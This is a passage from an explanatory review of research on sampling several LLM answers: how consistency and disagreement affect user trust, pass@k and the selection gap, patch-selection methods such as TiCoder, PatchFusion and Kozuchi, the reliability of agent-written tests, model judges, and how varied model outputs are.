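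The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. An experiment with one question about one fact can't establish that threshold. They also note that comparing even two mathematical or logical passages might overload readers.

### Ten answers side by side

Swoopes and colleagues showed people more answers and asked about trust directly. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students and many in computer science. Each person considered one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle about siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, or how a senior engineer should balance work and life. Everyone saw a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten, and another set of ten in which matching colours marked similar sentences. After each, they filled in questionnaires on workload,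 trust and how human the system seemed.

The researchers found no significant difference between the three displays on any of the questionnaires, but with 19 participants, they could have missed a moderate effect. Reported workload did not rise significantly either, although ten answers take more effort to read than one. The researchers suspect that some people did not engage with all ten.

The interviews are more informative because they show what people inferred from the samples. Several participants treated consistency as a sign of accuracy. One in the Jupiter group said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the repetition meant the model might be drawing on a reliable source or database. Seeing several answers made these two less inclined to check, the opposite of what designers of such displays want. Checking less would be reasonable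 only if models seldom repeated their mistakes.

One participant who had the logic puzzle would have been inclined to trust a single answer, because working out the puzzle takes effort. But seeing several different answers suggested to this participant that the model had "no idea what it's talking about".

But variety did not always lower trust. One participant in the lightbulb group thought the extra facts in the ten answers showed that the system was capable and knowledgeable, "whether some of the facts are true or not". A participant in the work-life group trusted a larger set more because it was more likely to contain something they approved of. People seem to lose trust when they think only one of the answers can be right, but the same amount of variation can impress them when they think the answers add to one another.

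The logic puzzle also shows how consistent answers can mislead. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, and Clarissa has a brother while Olive has a sister. The task is to identify which of the three has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Of the ten GPT-4 answers that the paper prints, eight open by naming Keira, who has no elder siblings. Some of the eight contradict themselves a few lines later, but anyone who skimmed the first sentences and went with the majority would have been wrong.

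### Making samples easier to compare

People may fail to benefit from several answers because comparing long texts is hard. Before building a tool to help with this, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (*RELIC*, 2024) watched five people, among them a journalist and two researchers in language processing, answer factual questions using passages from GPT-3. The participants knew that the passages might be inaccurate and could generate as many as they liked, but none generated more than five per question. One participant would have trusted the model if three passages agreed, despite recognising that three were too few, and said that comparing more was not feasible. Given ten, this person would have picked three at random. Another complained of having to go back and forth between passages and memorise everything.

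They also used different rules to decide which claims to accept. Two accepted a claim if more samples supported it than contradicted it. Another rejected any claim that a sample contradicted, but not claims that some samples merely left out. A fourth rejected claims that appeared only occasionally, even when nothing contradicted them. Careful readers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same samples.

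Their tool, RELIC, does most of the comparing for the user. It shows one answer and checks it against other samples from the same model in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into small claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish".
2. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
3. A second model looks for the answer to that question in each of the other samples.
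4. A third model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Spanish" and "from Spain" count as one.

Small bars above the key words show how many samples support or contradict each one. Users can click a word to see the alternatives and the sentences they come from. They can also edit the text and see how well the samples support the new version.

Cheng and colleagues asked ten people to use RELIC to verify a biography of Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic flamingo, written by OpenAI's InstructGPT. All ten said that in an ordinary chat interface they would never deliberately ask the same thing several times and compare the replies. This fits the survey finding that comparing chatbots is one of the least common ways of checking an answer. With RELIC, they readily looked through the samples, and all of them edited the text more than once. Some made doubtful claims vaguer instead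 of deleting them. One changed the year Featherstone entered a hall of fame from "2007" to "2000s" because the samples gave different years, all after 2000.

That is a sensible way to use disagreement, because the vaguer statement includes only what the samples have in common. But participants did not always follow the samples. One kept the phrase "after much trial and error" because it made sense, although no other sample supported it.

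Cheng and colleagues conclude that RELIC helps users verify text better, but their evidence comes from observation and self-reports. Participants rated RELIC's ease of use at 5.7 out of 7 and their confidence when using it at 4.6. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the edited biographies contained fewer errors. It does show that a better interface can get people to look at samples they would otherwise ignore. Three participants also wanted evidence from outside the model, one of them after seeing models make confident errors. Cheng and colleagues also warn that consistency does not guarantee truth, for instance when a model's information is out of date.

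### Contradictions inside one answer

A single reply can also contradict itself, as in the GPT-4 answers that name Keira and then explain that her brother must be younger. A reader can notice this without seeing a second answer, whereas two conflicting samples may each look coherent. Results about one kind of inconsistency therefore don't necessarily apply to the other.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT and noticed that the participants took inconsistencies as a sign of unreliability. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model, Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

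Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, and they increased reliance on correct ones. That combination is more useful than the general reluctance in the Nobel experiment.

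The finding about inconsistencies rests on a small set of texts, as only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. The researchers used inconsistencies that had arisen naturally instead of inserting them into otherwise identical explanations, so those three may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, built on this experiment with a study of 604 people. Some participants watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions; others watched nothing. The machine video, which explained how models generate text, made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses. People who know roughly how a model works may therefore be more wary of contradictions.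 Chen and colleagues also describe the earlier experiment as showing that people are largely sensitive to whether a response is consistent, but less so to whether it is correct. If so, people can miss a wrong answer that is consistent, either within one reply or across several.

### When people can consult other sources

Participants in the Nobel experiment could use only the passages and what they already knew. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied a more realistic situation. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could search the web or use any other AI tool, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. The sources were therefore the chatbot, websites and other AI systems rather than repeated samples from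 one model.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The most common reason they gave for picking an answer was that sources agreed on it. Many had checked the chatbot against web results and preferred the web when the two conflicted. People evidently apply the idea behind majority voting without anyone having explained it to them.

Agreement between sources was weak evidence that an answer was correct in this experiment, because the sources shared errors. For each question, the researchers had given the chatbot the most common misleading answer they found in search results. In one question, participants had to name the first non-primate animals shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a later study of Asian elephants became better known, and several sources wrongly describe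 it as the first. A participant who got "elephants" from the chatbot could easily find a web page that gave the same answer. Yazan and colleagues think many people started their search from the chatbot's answer and accepted it once they found one match. This may explain why people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall. This is only a correlation, and it reflects differences between people, because participants did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. When the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, the correlation was significant only where the chatbot had been right. The second AI tool seems to have helped people accept correct answers more than catch wrong ones.

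Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who never check therefore need some warning, and seeing two answers conflict might provide it. But Yazan and colleagues did not test this, since everyone began with a single chatbot answer.

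### Caution, reliance and comprehension

There is fairly good evidence that disagreement between answers makes people more cautious. It lowered their opinion of the AI in the Nobel experiment, and several participants in the GPT-4 interviews described the same reaction. The drawback is that people relied less on right answers as well as wrong ones. The one experiment that measured comprehension gives little reason to expect an improvement.

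When several AI answers agree, people feel reassured and become less careful, though they seldom know whether the answers match because they are right or because they share an error. Seeing several answers may therefore make people more careful on some questions and less careful on others, depending on whether the answers agree.

None of these studies tested whether people who see a conflict go on to check it, or whether they check the right things, which is what would matter most to the developer with four patches. Lee and colleagues did not let participants search, so those who doubted the passages had to rely on how many passages gave each answer, which were written more convincingly, or their own first guess. The developer can look up the tax authority's rule, and her extra caution will improve the invoices only if she does.

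## The view that a solution must be chosen by an outside check

People who hold this view think the developer can only find out which patch is correct by looking up the tax rule. They agree that extra patches raise the chance of having a correct one. But the four diffs look the same whichever way the law requires the shop to round, so comparing them can't show the developer which one is right.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about CodeT, a method in which a model writes both the programs and the tests. CodeT favours programs that pass many tests and tests that many programs pass. Fakhoury and colleagues argue that users have no more reason to trust the program CodeT picks than one taken straight from the model, because nobody has established what the program should do.

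More candidates raise coverage as a matter of arithmetic. Whether comparison can choose among them has to be tested, and comparison worked better on collections of software patches than this view predicts.

### Coverage and the selection gap

Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ candidates is correct. To estimate it for one problem, a researcher generates $n$ candidates, checks them all and counts the correct ones. If $c$ is now that count, not the collision rate, the estimate is

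$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to draw $k$ of the $n$ candidates, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain no correct one. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing only wrong candidates.

Suppose a model writes ten patches for a bug and two are correct. If a developer draws four of the ten at random, 70 of the 210 possible sets contain only wrong patches, so her chance of having at least one correct patch is $1 - 70/210$, or 67%. If she then picks one of her four at random, she is right only 20% of the time, the same as if she had asked for a single patch. Drawing eight patches raises her chance of having a correct one to 98%, but a random pick is still right 20% of the time.

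The selection gap is the difference between coverage and how often the chosen candidate is correct. With four draws and a random pick, it is 47 percentage points. A majority vote can widen the gap. If the eight wrong patches all make the same change, the two correct ones can at best tie the vote, which happens in 28 of the 210 possible draws. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote picks a correct patch about 7% of the time.

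A simpler estimate of coverage, $1 - (1 - c/n)^k$, gives 59% for the same numbers. It treats $c/n$ as the model's exact success rate, which makes the result too low on average. The formula with binomial coefficients averages over every set of four among the ten independent samples. This avoids the bias because each set is itself four independent samples.

Researchers can measure coverage on a benchmark because it comes with tests that identify the correct candidates. The developer can't tell whether her four patches include a correct one without checking them, and once she has checked them she no longer needs an estimate of coverage.

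### Finding an input that separates the candidates

Comparison can still help her decide what to check. Here are simplified versions of the two kinds of patch, with prices in cents:

```python
def tax_by_line(prices, rate):
    return sum(round(p * rate) for p in prices)

def tax_on_total(prices, rate):
    return round(sum(prices) * rate)
```

At a tax rate of 10%, both functions return 35 cents for items costing $1.00 and $2.50, so a test with those prices can't tell them apart. For three items at $1.04 each, the first function rounds the tax on each item from 10.4 cents down to 10 and returns 30. The second rounds the total tax from 31.2 cents down to 31. Those three items are a distinguishing input, meaning one on which two candidates behave differently.

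The developer can now ask the accountant whether the tax on three items at $1.04 should be 30 or 31 cents. That question is much easier to answer than whether a patch is correct, and an old invoice might already contain the answer. The developer found the question by comparing the patches, but needs an outside source to answer it. Both patches could also be wrong, because if the law requires the shop to round every line up, the tax is 33 cents.

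Fakhoury and colleagues automated this process in a tool called TiCoder. The user describes a function, and a model writes several programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and looks for the test that divides the programs most evenly. If $G_t^+$ is the set of programs that pass test $t$ and $G_t^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

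A test scores 0 if every program passes it and 1 if half of them do. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test, and she says whether it describes what she wants. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with her answer and can repeat the process with another test. If eight programs all behave differently and each test divides them evenly, three answers leave one program.

In the paper's example, a function should accept two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". One of three candidate programs wrongly allows a capital at the start, another wrongly allows longer chains such as "aa_bb_cc", and the third is correct. The model also wrote three tests, but two of them have the wrong expected result. The program that allows a capital passes all three tests, while the correct program passes only one. Ranking the programs by the number of tests they pass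 would put a wrong program first and the correct one last. But both wrong programs pass the same faulty test, so a user can eliminate them both by rejecting it.

This method can't find an error that all the candidates share. If all four invoice patches rounded each line, they would give the same output for every input, and the developer would have no reason to ask about the order of rounding.

### Programmers with five suggestions

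Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers from industry and universities. Each participant did three short Python tasks, one without TiCoder and one with each of two versions of it. Each task came with five suggestions, four faulty programs by GPT-3.5 and the correct solution from the benchmark. In one version of TiCoder, participants judged whether each of two tests should pass. In the other, they saw only the tests' inputs and supplied the outputs. They could run the code in all three conditions.

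| | Without TiCoder | Judging two tests | Supplying two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time | 5.5 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

The improvement from judging tests was statistically significant, but the smaller improvement from supplying outputs was not. Both versions significantly reduced workload, but the differences in time were not significant.

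Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose from. The researchers had picked tests that eliminated at least one faulty program, so participants who judged the tests correctly saw three or four suggestions instead of five. That raises the chance of guessing right from 20% to between 25% and 33%, far too little to explain the rise from 40% to 84%.

The outside evidence in this study was the participants' own understanding of the task, which was sometimes wrong. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test that gave 0 as the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 approved it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half of them answered 3. They might have approved a test that wrongly gave 3 as the answer. When a user answers wrongly about a test, TiCoder discards every correct program.

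Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who never makes such mistakes, using each benchmark's reference solution to answer the questions. Within five questions, the share of problems on which the top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average across four models and two benchmarks. Real users would probably gain less because they sometimes answer incorrectly.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tried a different aid, an editor that displayed a program's computed values beside each line and updated them as the user edited the code. Eight of their 17 participants, most of them students, used this display. The other nine had to run the code and add print statements to see the values.

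Both groups did two tasks, each with five suggestions. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, settling ties alphabetically, and none of its suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

On each task, all eight participants with the live display judged the suggestions successfully, compared with six of the nine without it. Ferdowsi and colleagues counted as successful people who found the fault in a suggestion but ran out of time to repair it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task). The live display significantly reduced four of five workload measures on the dog task, but none on the letter task, where participants spent much of their effort on repairs.

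The three people who accepted a wrong program on the letter task all missed that it broke ties incorrectly. One never ran the code. The other two each ran only one suggestion on the example string, although that string contained a tie and other suggestions returned different results for it. One of these two also relied on an incorrect code comment that ties were broken alphabetically.

The letter task also shows that someone comparing candidates needs a way to reject them all, because one of five programs will always look best, even if none works.

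### Choosing patches by their overlap

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, tested automatic selection on a much larger scale than the user studies, in which people looked at a few short functions. They collected patches from public leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 bugs in other languages. A patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, which the selection methods had no access to.

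The Verified patches came from six systems, whose models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Doubao-Seed-Code. Of the 500 bugs, 443 had been solved by at least one system, but the best single system had solved only 396.

Yang and colleagues built a program called PatchFusion that picks a patch without running tests or querying a model. It merges identical patches and counts the copies of each. It then groups patches that change the same files and use the same names in the code. The overlap between two patches is the number of files or names they share divided by the number that appear in either. From the strongest group, PatchFusion picks a representative patch, favouring one that systems submitted more often and that overlaps more with the others. Finally, it may rebuild this patch from small edits that appear in several candidates and drop edits that appear in no other candidate.

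| How the final patch was chosen | Verified (500 bugs) | Multilingual (300 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick (expected result) | 388 | 212 |
| Best single system | 396 | 218 |
| Most common identical patch | 384 | 217 |
| Most common identical patch among those passing existing tests | 392 | 222 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 396 | 214 |
| Patch with the most typical wording | 403 | 219 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 |
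| At least one candidate correct | 443 | 263 |

A vote that counted only identical patches as agreeing did slightly worse than a random pick on the Verified bugs. This is unsurprising, since two correct patches can differ in a variable name. Looser measures of similarity did better, and PatchFusion did best, closing about 70% of the gap between a random pick and full coverage on Verified and just under half on Multilingual.

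These results contradict the strict claim that comparing candidates can't show which is correct. Correct patches for the same bug tended to resemble one another more than wrong ones did, so overlap is evidence of correctness. PatchFusion even beat a method that used tests.

However, that method used weak tests, the projects' existing regression tests, which check whether a patch breaks something that used to work. They don't check whether it fixes the reported bug, so a patch that does nothing useful can pass. PatchFusion's success shows that a good comparison can beat a poor outside check, but not how the program would compare with a test written for the bug itself.

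PatchFusion also fixed some bugs by building a new patch from parts of the submitted ones. In one case, the web framework Django started a database program with an empty set of environment variables, and the repair had to change two places in the code. None of the six submitted patches worked, but three had the right edit for one place and three had the right edit for the other. PatchFusion combined the two edits into a patch that passed. Without this combining step, it solved 421 of the Verified bugs and missed 22 for which the collection held a correct patch. In 16 of those 22 cases, overlap led it to the group containing the correct patch, but it chose a different patch from that group. A distinguishing input might have separated the two.

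PatchFusion depends on the mix of candidates too. Yang and colleagues also tested it on 371 Java bugs, with ten patches per bug from a single model. It found a patch that passed the stored tests for 87 bugs, compared with 62 for the best single sample. But as the number of samples rose from two to ten, the number of bugs it could have solved grew faster than the number it did solve, so the share it solved fell from 68% to 58%.

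Speed is a practical argument for comparing patches in this way. Once PatchFusion had loaded the candidates, the comparison took about 3 milliseconds per bug, while Yang and colleagues estimate that running the regression tests on every candidate took more than six minutes. But PatchFusion returns a patch for every bug, and a developer can't tell from the overlap whether hers is one of the 426 it solved or one of the 74 it didn't.

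### Running candidates on one another's tests

Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, used tests that the candidates' own authors had written. Their system, which the technology company Fujitsu developed, runs the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B eight times on each bug in SWE-bench Verified. Every run produces a patch, some tests meant to expose the bug and others meant to catch damage to existing behaviour. Kozuchi then runs each patch on the tests from all the runs. If patch $i$ passes a share $B_{ij}$ of run $j$'s bug tests and a share $R_{ij}$ of its regression tests, its score over $K$ runs is

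$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(0.3\,B_{ij} + 0.7\,R_{ij}\right)$$

The researchers gave regression tests more weight because a patch that breaks working software is harmful, and because the model's bug tests are fewer and less reliable. They did not tune the weights on the benchmark's results.

A single run solved 338.6 of the 500 bugs on average, and 408 were solved by at least one of the eight runs. Kozuchi's selection solved 376 in Fujitsu's own evaluation and 374 in the official one. Bahrami and colleagues estimated that the selection would have solved 346 if each patch had been scored only on the tests from its own run. That is fewer than the 362 solved by a baseline that ignored the tests and took the first candidate in an ordered list.

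A run's own tests probably help so little because they are based on the same misunderstanding as its patch. If that misunderstanding is that the shop should round each line, the patch will round each line and the test will require it. Tests from another run may be based on a different interpretation of the problem, so they have a better chance of exposing the mistake.

Choosing well mattered for only 174 of the bugs, because all eight runs solved 234 of the others and none solved the remaining 92. On the 174, a random pick would have been correct about 60% of the time, while Kozuchi's pick was correct about 82% of the time.

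The tests account for only part of this. On 304 of the 495 bugs for which Kozuchi had results, at least two different patches had practically the same best score, and the system chose the shortest. The tests were also only partly an outside check. Running them produced new evidence about how each patch behaved, but the same model had decided which behaviour was correct. In this respect the method resembles a vote among whole programs based on their outputs. If the model misreads a bug report in the same way in all eight runs, the wrong patches can pass every test.

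### Why passing the tests is not enough

A test runs a program on certain inputs and compares the results with what the test's author expected. A wrong patch can pass if its fault doesn't show up on those inputs or if the author expected the wrong result. A correct patch can also fail if the author demanded something the task didn't require.

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with tests written by current AI agents. For 619 software tasks, they collected 27,749 patches that had passed the official tests and 54,830 that had failed them. They then asked agents to write tests for each task and ran those tests on all the patches. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which an agent's tests reproduced the bug, accepted the reference solution and judged every other patch correctly.

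| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Fully reliable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

Full reliability is a strict standard, since a task had about 133 patches on average and failed the standard if even one verdict was wrong. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks whose bugs the agents could easily reproduce, so the figures describe difficult tasks. The first two columns show that the tests were quite informative even on these tasks.

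Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patch is correct if it passes the tests. Suppose a developer uses tests from GPT-5.6-sol, and one patch in four is correct. About half of the correct patches pass, which is about 12.6% of all patches. If every wrong patch that the tests failed to reject also passes, that adds another 8.6%. A patch that passes is then correct with probability $12.6/(12.6 + 8.6)$, or about 59%. This is much better than 25%, but still too low to justify applying the patch without reviewing it. And if only one of her four patches is correct, the tests reject it about half the time.

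In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its default settings listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty version and passed on the reference solution, which is how developers usually confirm that a test works. The test still accepted a wrong patch because, unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses. It also rejected a correct patch because it required an error message when the list was empty.

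The bug report didn't mention the order of the addresses or an empty list. The patch was therefore wrong by the standard of the official tests, but a user who didn't care about the order might have been happy with it. An outside check is only as good as its account of what the user needs. The failing test for the invoice bug was also incomplete, because it included no invoice on which the order of rounding mattered.

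### Models as judges

Tests take time to run, and many tasks have none, so developers often use another model to choose the answer. If that model is given only the task and the candidate answers, its only outside evidence is what it learned in training. Its training may have covered the relevant tax rule, but the developer would still have to check whether the model had recalled it correctly.

Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent model, the same patches as PatchFusion and asked it to pick one for each bug. Its picks solved 8 more Verified bugs and 2 more Multilingual bugs than random picks would on average. It helped more on the Java bugs, where 74 of its picks passed, compared with an expected 47 for random picks. About half of the Java patches did not compile, which may have made many of the wrong ones easier to recognise.

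When the researchers let the model write its own final patch based on the candidates, it solved 317 of the 500 Verified bugs, compared with 396 when it had to choose a candidate. In 96 cases, the software could not apply the model's patch because it was badly formed. In 92 cases, the model wrote a patch that failed even though the candidates already included a correct one. This result comes from one model under one set of instructions, but it is a reason to be careful with tools that merge several answers into one, as Perplexity's Model Council does. PatchFusion also combined candidates, but it accepted only edits that several of them shared.

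Superficial qualities can also lead models to choose the worse answer. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested models on pairs of answers in which one followed the instructions and the other only looked better. GPT-3.5 chose the right answer 36% of the time when it saw both together and 52% of the time when it scored them separately. GPT-4o did so 86% and 88% of the time, so most of the disadvantage of seeing both together had disappeared in the better model. On ordinary pairs, however, GPT-4o agreed with human judges more often when it saw both answers together (69%) than when it scored them separately (52%). The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer before choosing it.

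Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own answers, and that greater capability could even make the bias worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). This bias matters most when the candidate answers come from different models, or when one of them is a person's work. If they all come from the judge's own model, the judge can't favour that model over others, but it may make the same mistake that produced a wrong answer. Voting weighted by a model's confidence carries a similar risk, because the model is again assessing its own work.

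Even a fair judge may have no good candidate to choose. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. The leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported results for those two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

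Several attempts at a task may all fall short, but a judge that has to pick the best will still pick one. There is no test to run on a chart or a research plan, so the outside check has to be someone who knows what the work is for.

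## The view that alternatives are for exploring a problem

Someone who knows what a piece of work is for may still not have decided what matters most in it, such as whether a report should be short or thorough, or whether a program should be simple to run or easy to expand. People who ask for alternatives at this stage want to see the options, the drawbacks of each, and what they forgot to specify. They then choose the option that fits. OpenAI described the purpose of Codex's multiple attempts similarly.

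In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) give writing as an example. There is no objectively correct next sentence, and only the writer knows what she wants to convey. A model that drafts the sentence makes choices for her, and she can't overrule a choice she hasn't noticed. A second draft can help her notice it.

Suppose the developer with the invoice bug must also decide where the shop's website should store its sessions, the records of who is logged in. She asks a chatbot for three different designs.

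| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Web server's memory | Fast, with nothing else to run | A restart logs everyone out, and a second server can't see the sessions |
| Shared database | Any server can read a session or end it at once | Another service to run and query |
| Signed token in the visitor's browser | The server stores nothing | Hard to end a session before the token expires |

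All three designs can work. By comparing them, she learns that the choice depends on two things she hadn't mentioned: whether the shop will need a second server and whether staff must be able to log out a stolen account immediately. If staff need to do that, the database is probably the best fit. A shop with other needs could reasonably choose another design.

### Requested alternatives and independent samples

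The developer asked for different designs, so she can learn very little about the model's reliability from the differences between them. The model might recommend the database in 19 of 20 separate chats, or it might be evenly split between two designs. Her list would contain three different designs either way, so she can't use it to tell which is true.

Now suppose she asks how many sessions will be open at once if 1,200 visitors log in every hour, evenly spread, and each session lasts 30 minutes. She asks in three separate chats and gets 600, 600 and 36,000. She didn't ask for different answers, so the disagreement is informative. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, three samples will disagree about 14% of the time. If it is evenly split between two answers, they will disagree 75% of the time, about five times as often.

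It also proves that at least one answer is wrong. The correct answer is 600, because half an hour's worth of logins is open at any moment. The third sample multiplied 1,200 by 30 without converting minutes to hours.

The developer could ask for a single recommendation in several new chats to find out which session design the model usually recommends. That would measure the model's tendencies, which may have nothing to do with her shop. In an extreme example from *SimpleStrat*, a presentation on making answers more varied, a model playing rock paper scissors chose "rock" 99 times out of 100, even though the question has no correct answer.

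Asking a model for several alternatives in one reply is often better for exploring a problem than sampling answers independently, because the model has the earlier alternatives in its context and can avoid repeating them. In an experiment in *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), independent samples covered only 11 distinct ways to solve a problem before new ones became very rare. Asking for 5 or 10 different solutions in each reply uncovered strategies that the independent samples missed.

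### When different methods should agree

Asking for alternatives can provide some evidence of correctness when a problem has a single numerical answer, because all valid methods must give the same number. The developer could ask the chatbot to calculate the number of open sessions by multiplying the login rate by the session length, and also to simulate an hour of logins and count the open sessions. If the multiplication had a mistake with units, the simulation probably wouldn't give the same wrong number.

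But if both calculations are in one reply, the model has the first result in its context when it writes the second. *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (2023) measured how often this spreads errors. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solve problems by five approaches in one reply, then took the cases in which all five gave the same wrong answer and reran the last two approaches in a separate session. If the model did not reproduce the wrong answers within three attempts, they concluded that the earlier approaches had probably influenced the later ones. They estimated that errors spread at a rate of 6.2% for GPT-4 and 5.5% for GPT-3.5. This may be an underestimate, because one repeat of the errors in three attempts was enough to rule out influence.

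More recently, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) tested five small Qwen3 models on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*. The models either generated five independent samples or gave one solution at a time, with the earlier solutions in the prompt and a request for a new one. Each cell below lists the figure for independent samples first, then the figure for solutions requested one at a time.

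| Model | Average accuracy | Share of calculation steps that were distinct | Different final answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91% / 87% | 33% / 60% | 1.13 / 1.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% / 91% | 35% / 80% | 1.06 / 1.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% / 73% | 32% / 59% | 1.05 / 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92% / 89% | 48% / 56% | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89% / 87% | 31% / 62% | 1.24 / 1.16 |

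Requesting new solutions made the calculations more varied for every model. But for all models except Qwen3-14B, the final answers agreed with one another slightly more than those of independent samples did, and were no more accurate. The models may have fitted later solutions to earlier answers, but this evidence is only suggestive because the differences are small and the program that extracted the solutions sometimes failed.

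The developer can avoid the problem by asking for each method in a separate chat. Agreement is then better evidence that the answers are correct, although the AI could still misread the question the same way in both chats.

### How varied the answers are

Sampling a model repeatedly is a poor way to explore a problem if it keeps producing the same few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests selected from 26,000 that people had sent to chatbots. Each model responded to each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical texts. The average similarity between one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models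 were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so asking another company's model may add fewer new ideas than a user expects.

In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They saw two main clusters on a two-dimensional map of the responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each of the 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other images, such as a candle and a glacier, were rarer still. Much of this variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors. Of the 617 responses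 that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. A user who samples ten responses should therefore expect the river in eight or nine of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned what the similarity scores mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. A revised version of their paper says that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Answers to one request share a topic, a length and a style, which accounts for much of the similarity but not all of it, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. People also repeat ideas, and have compared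 time to a river since antiquity, but neither team has a usable sample of human answers. The models clearly repeat themselves often, but it is unclear whether they do so more than a group of people would.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* notes that narrow output can improve performance, for example when models more often produce efficient code. This may help a developer who wants one good function, but it won't help someone looking for a new approach.

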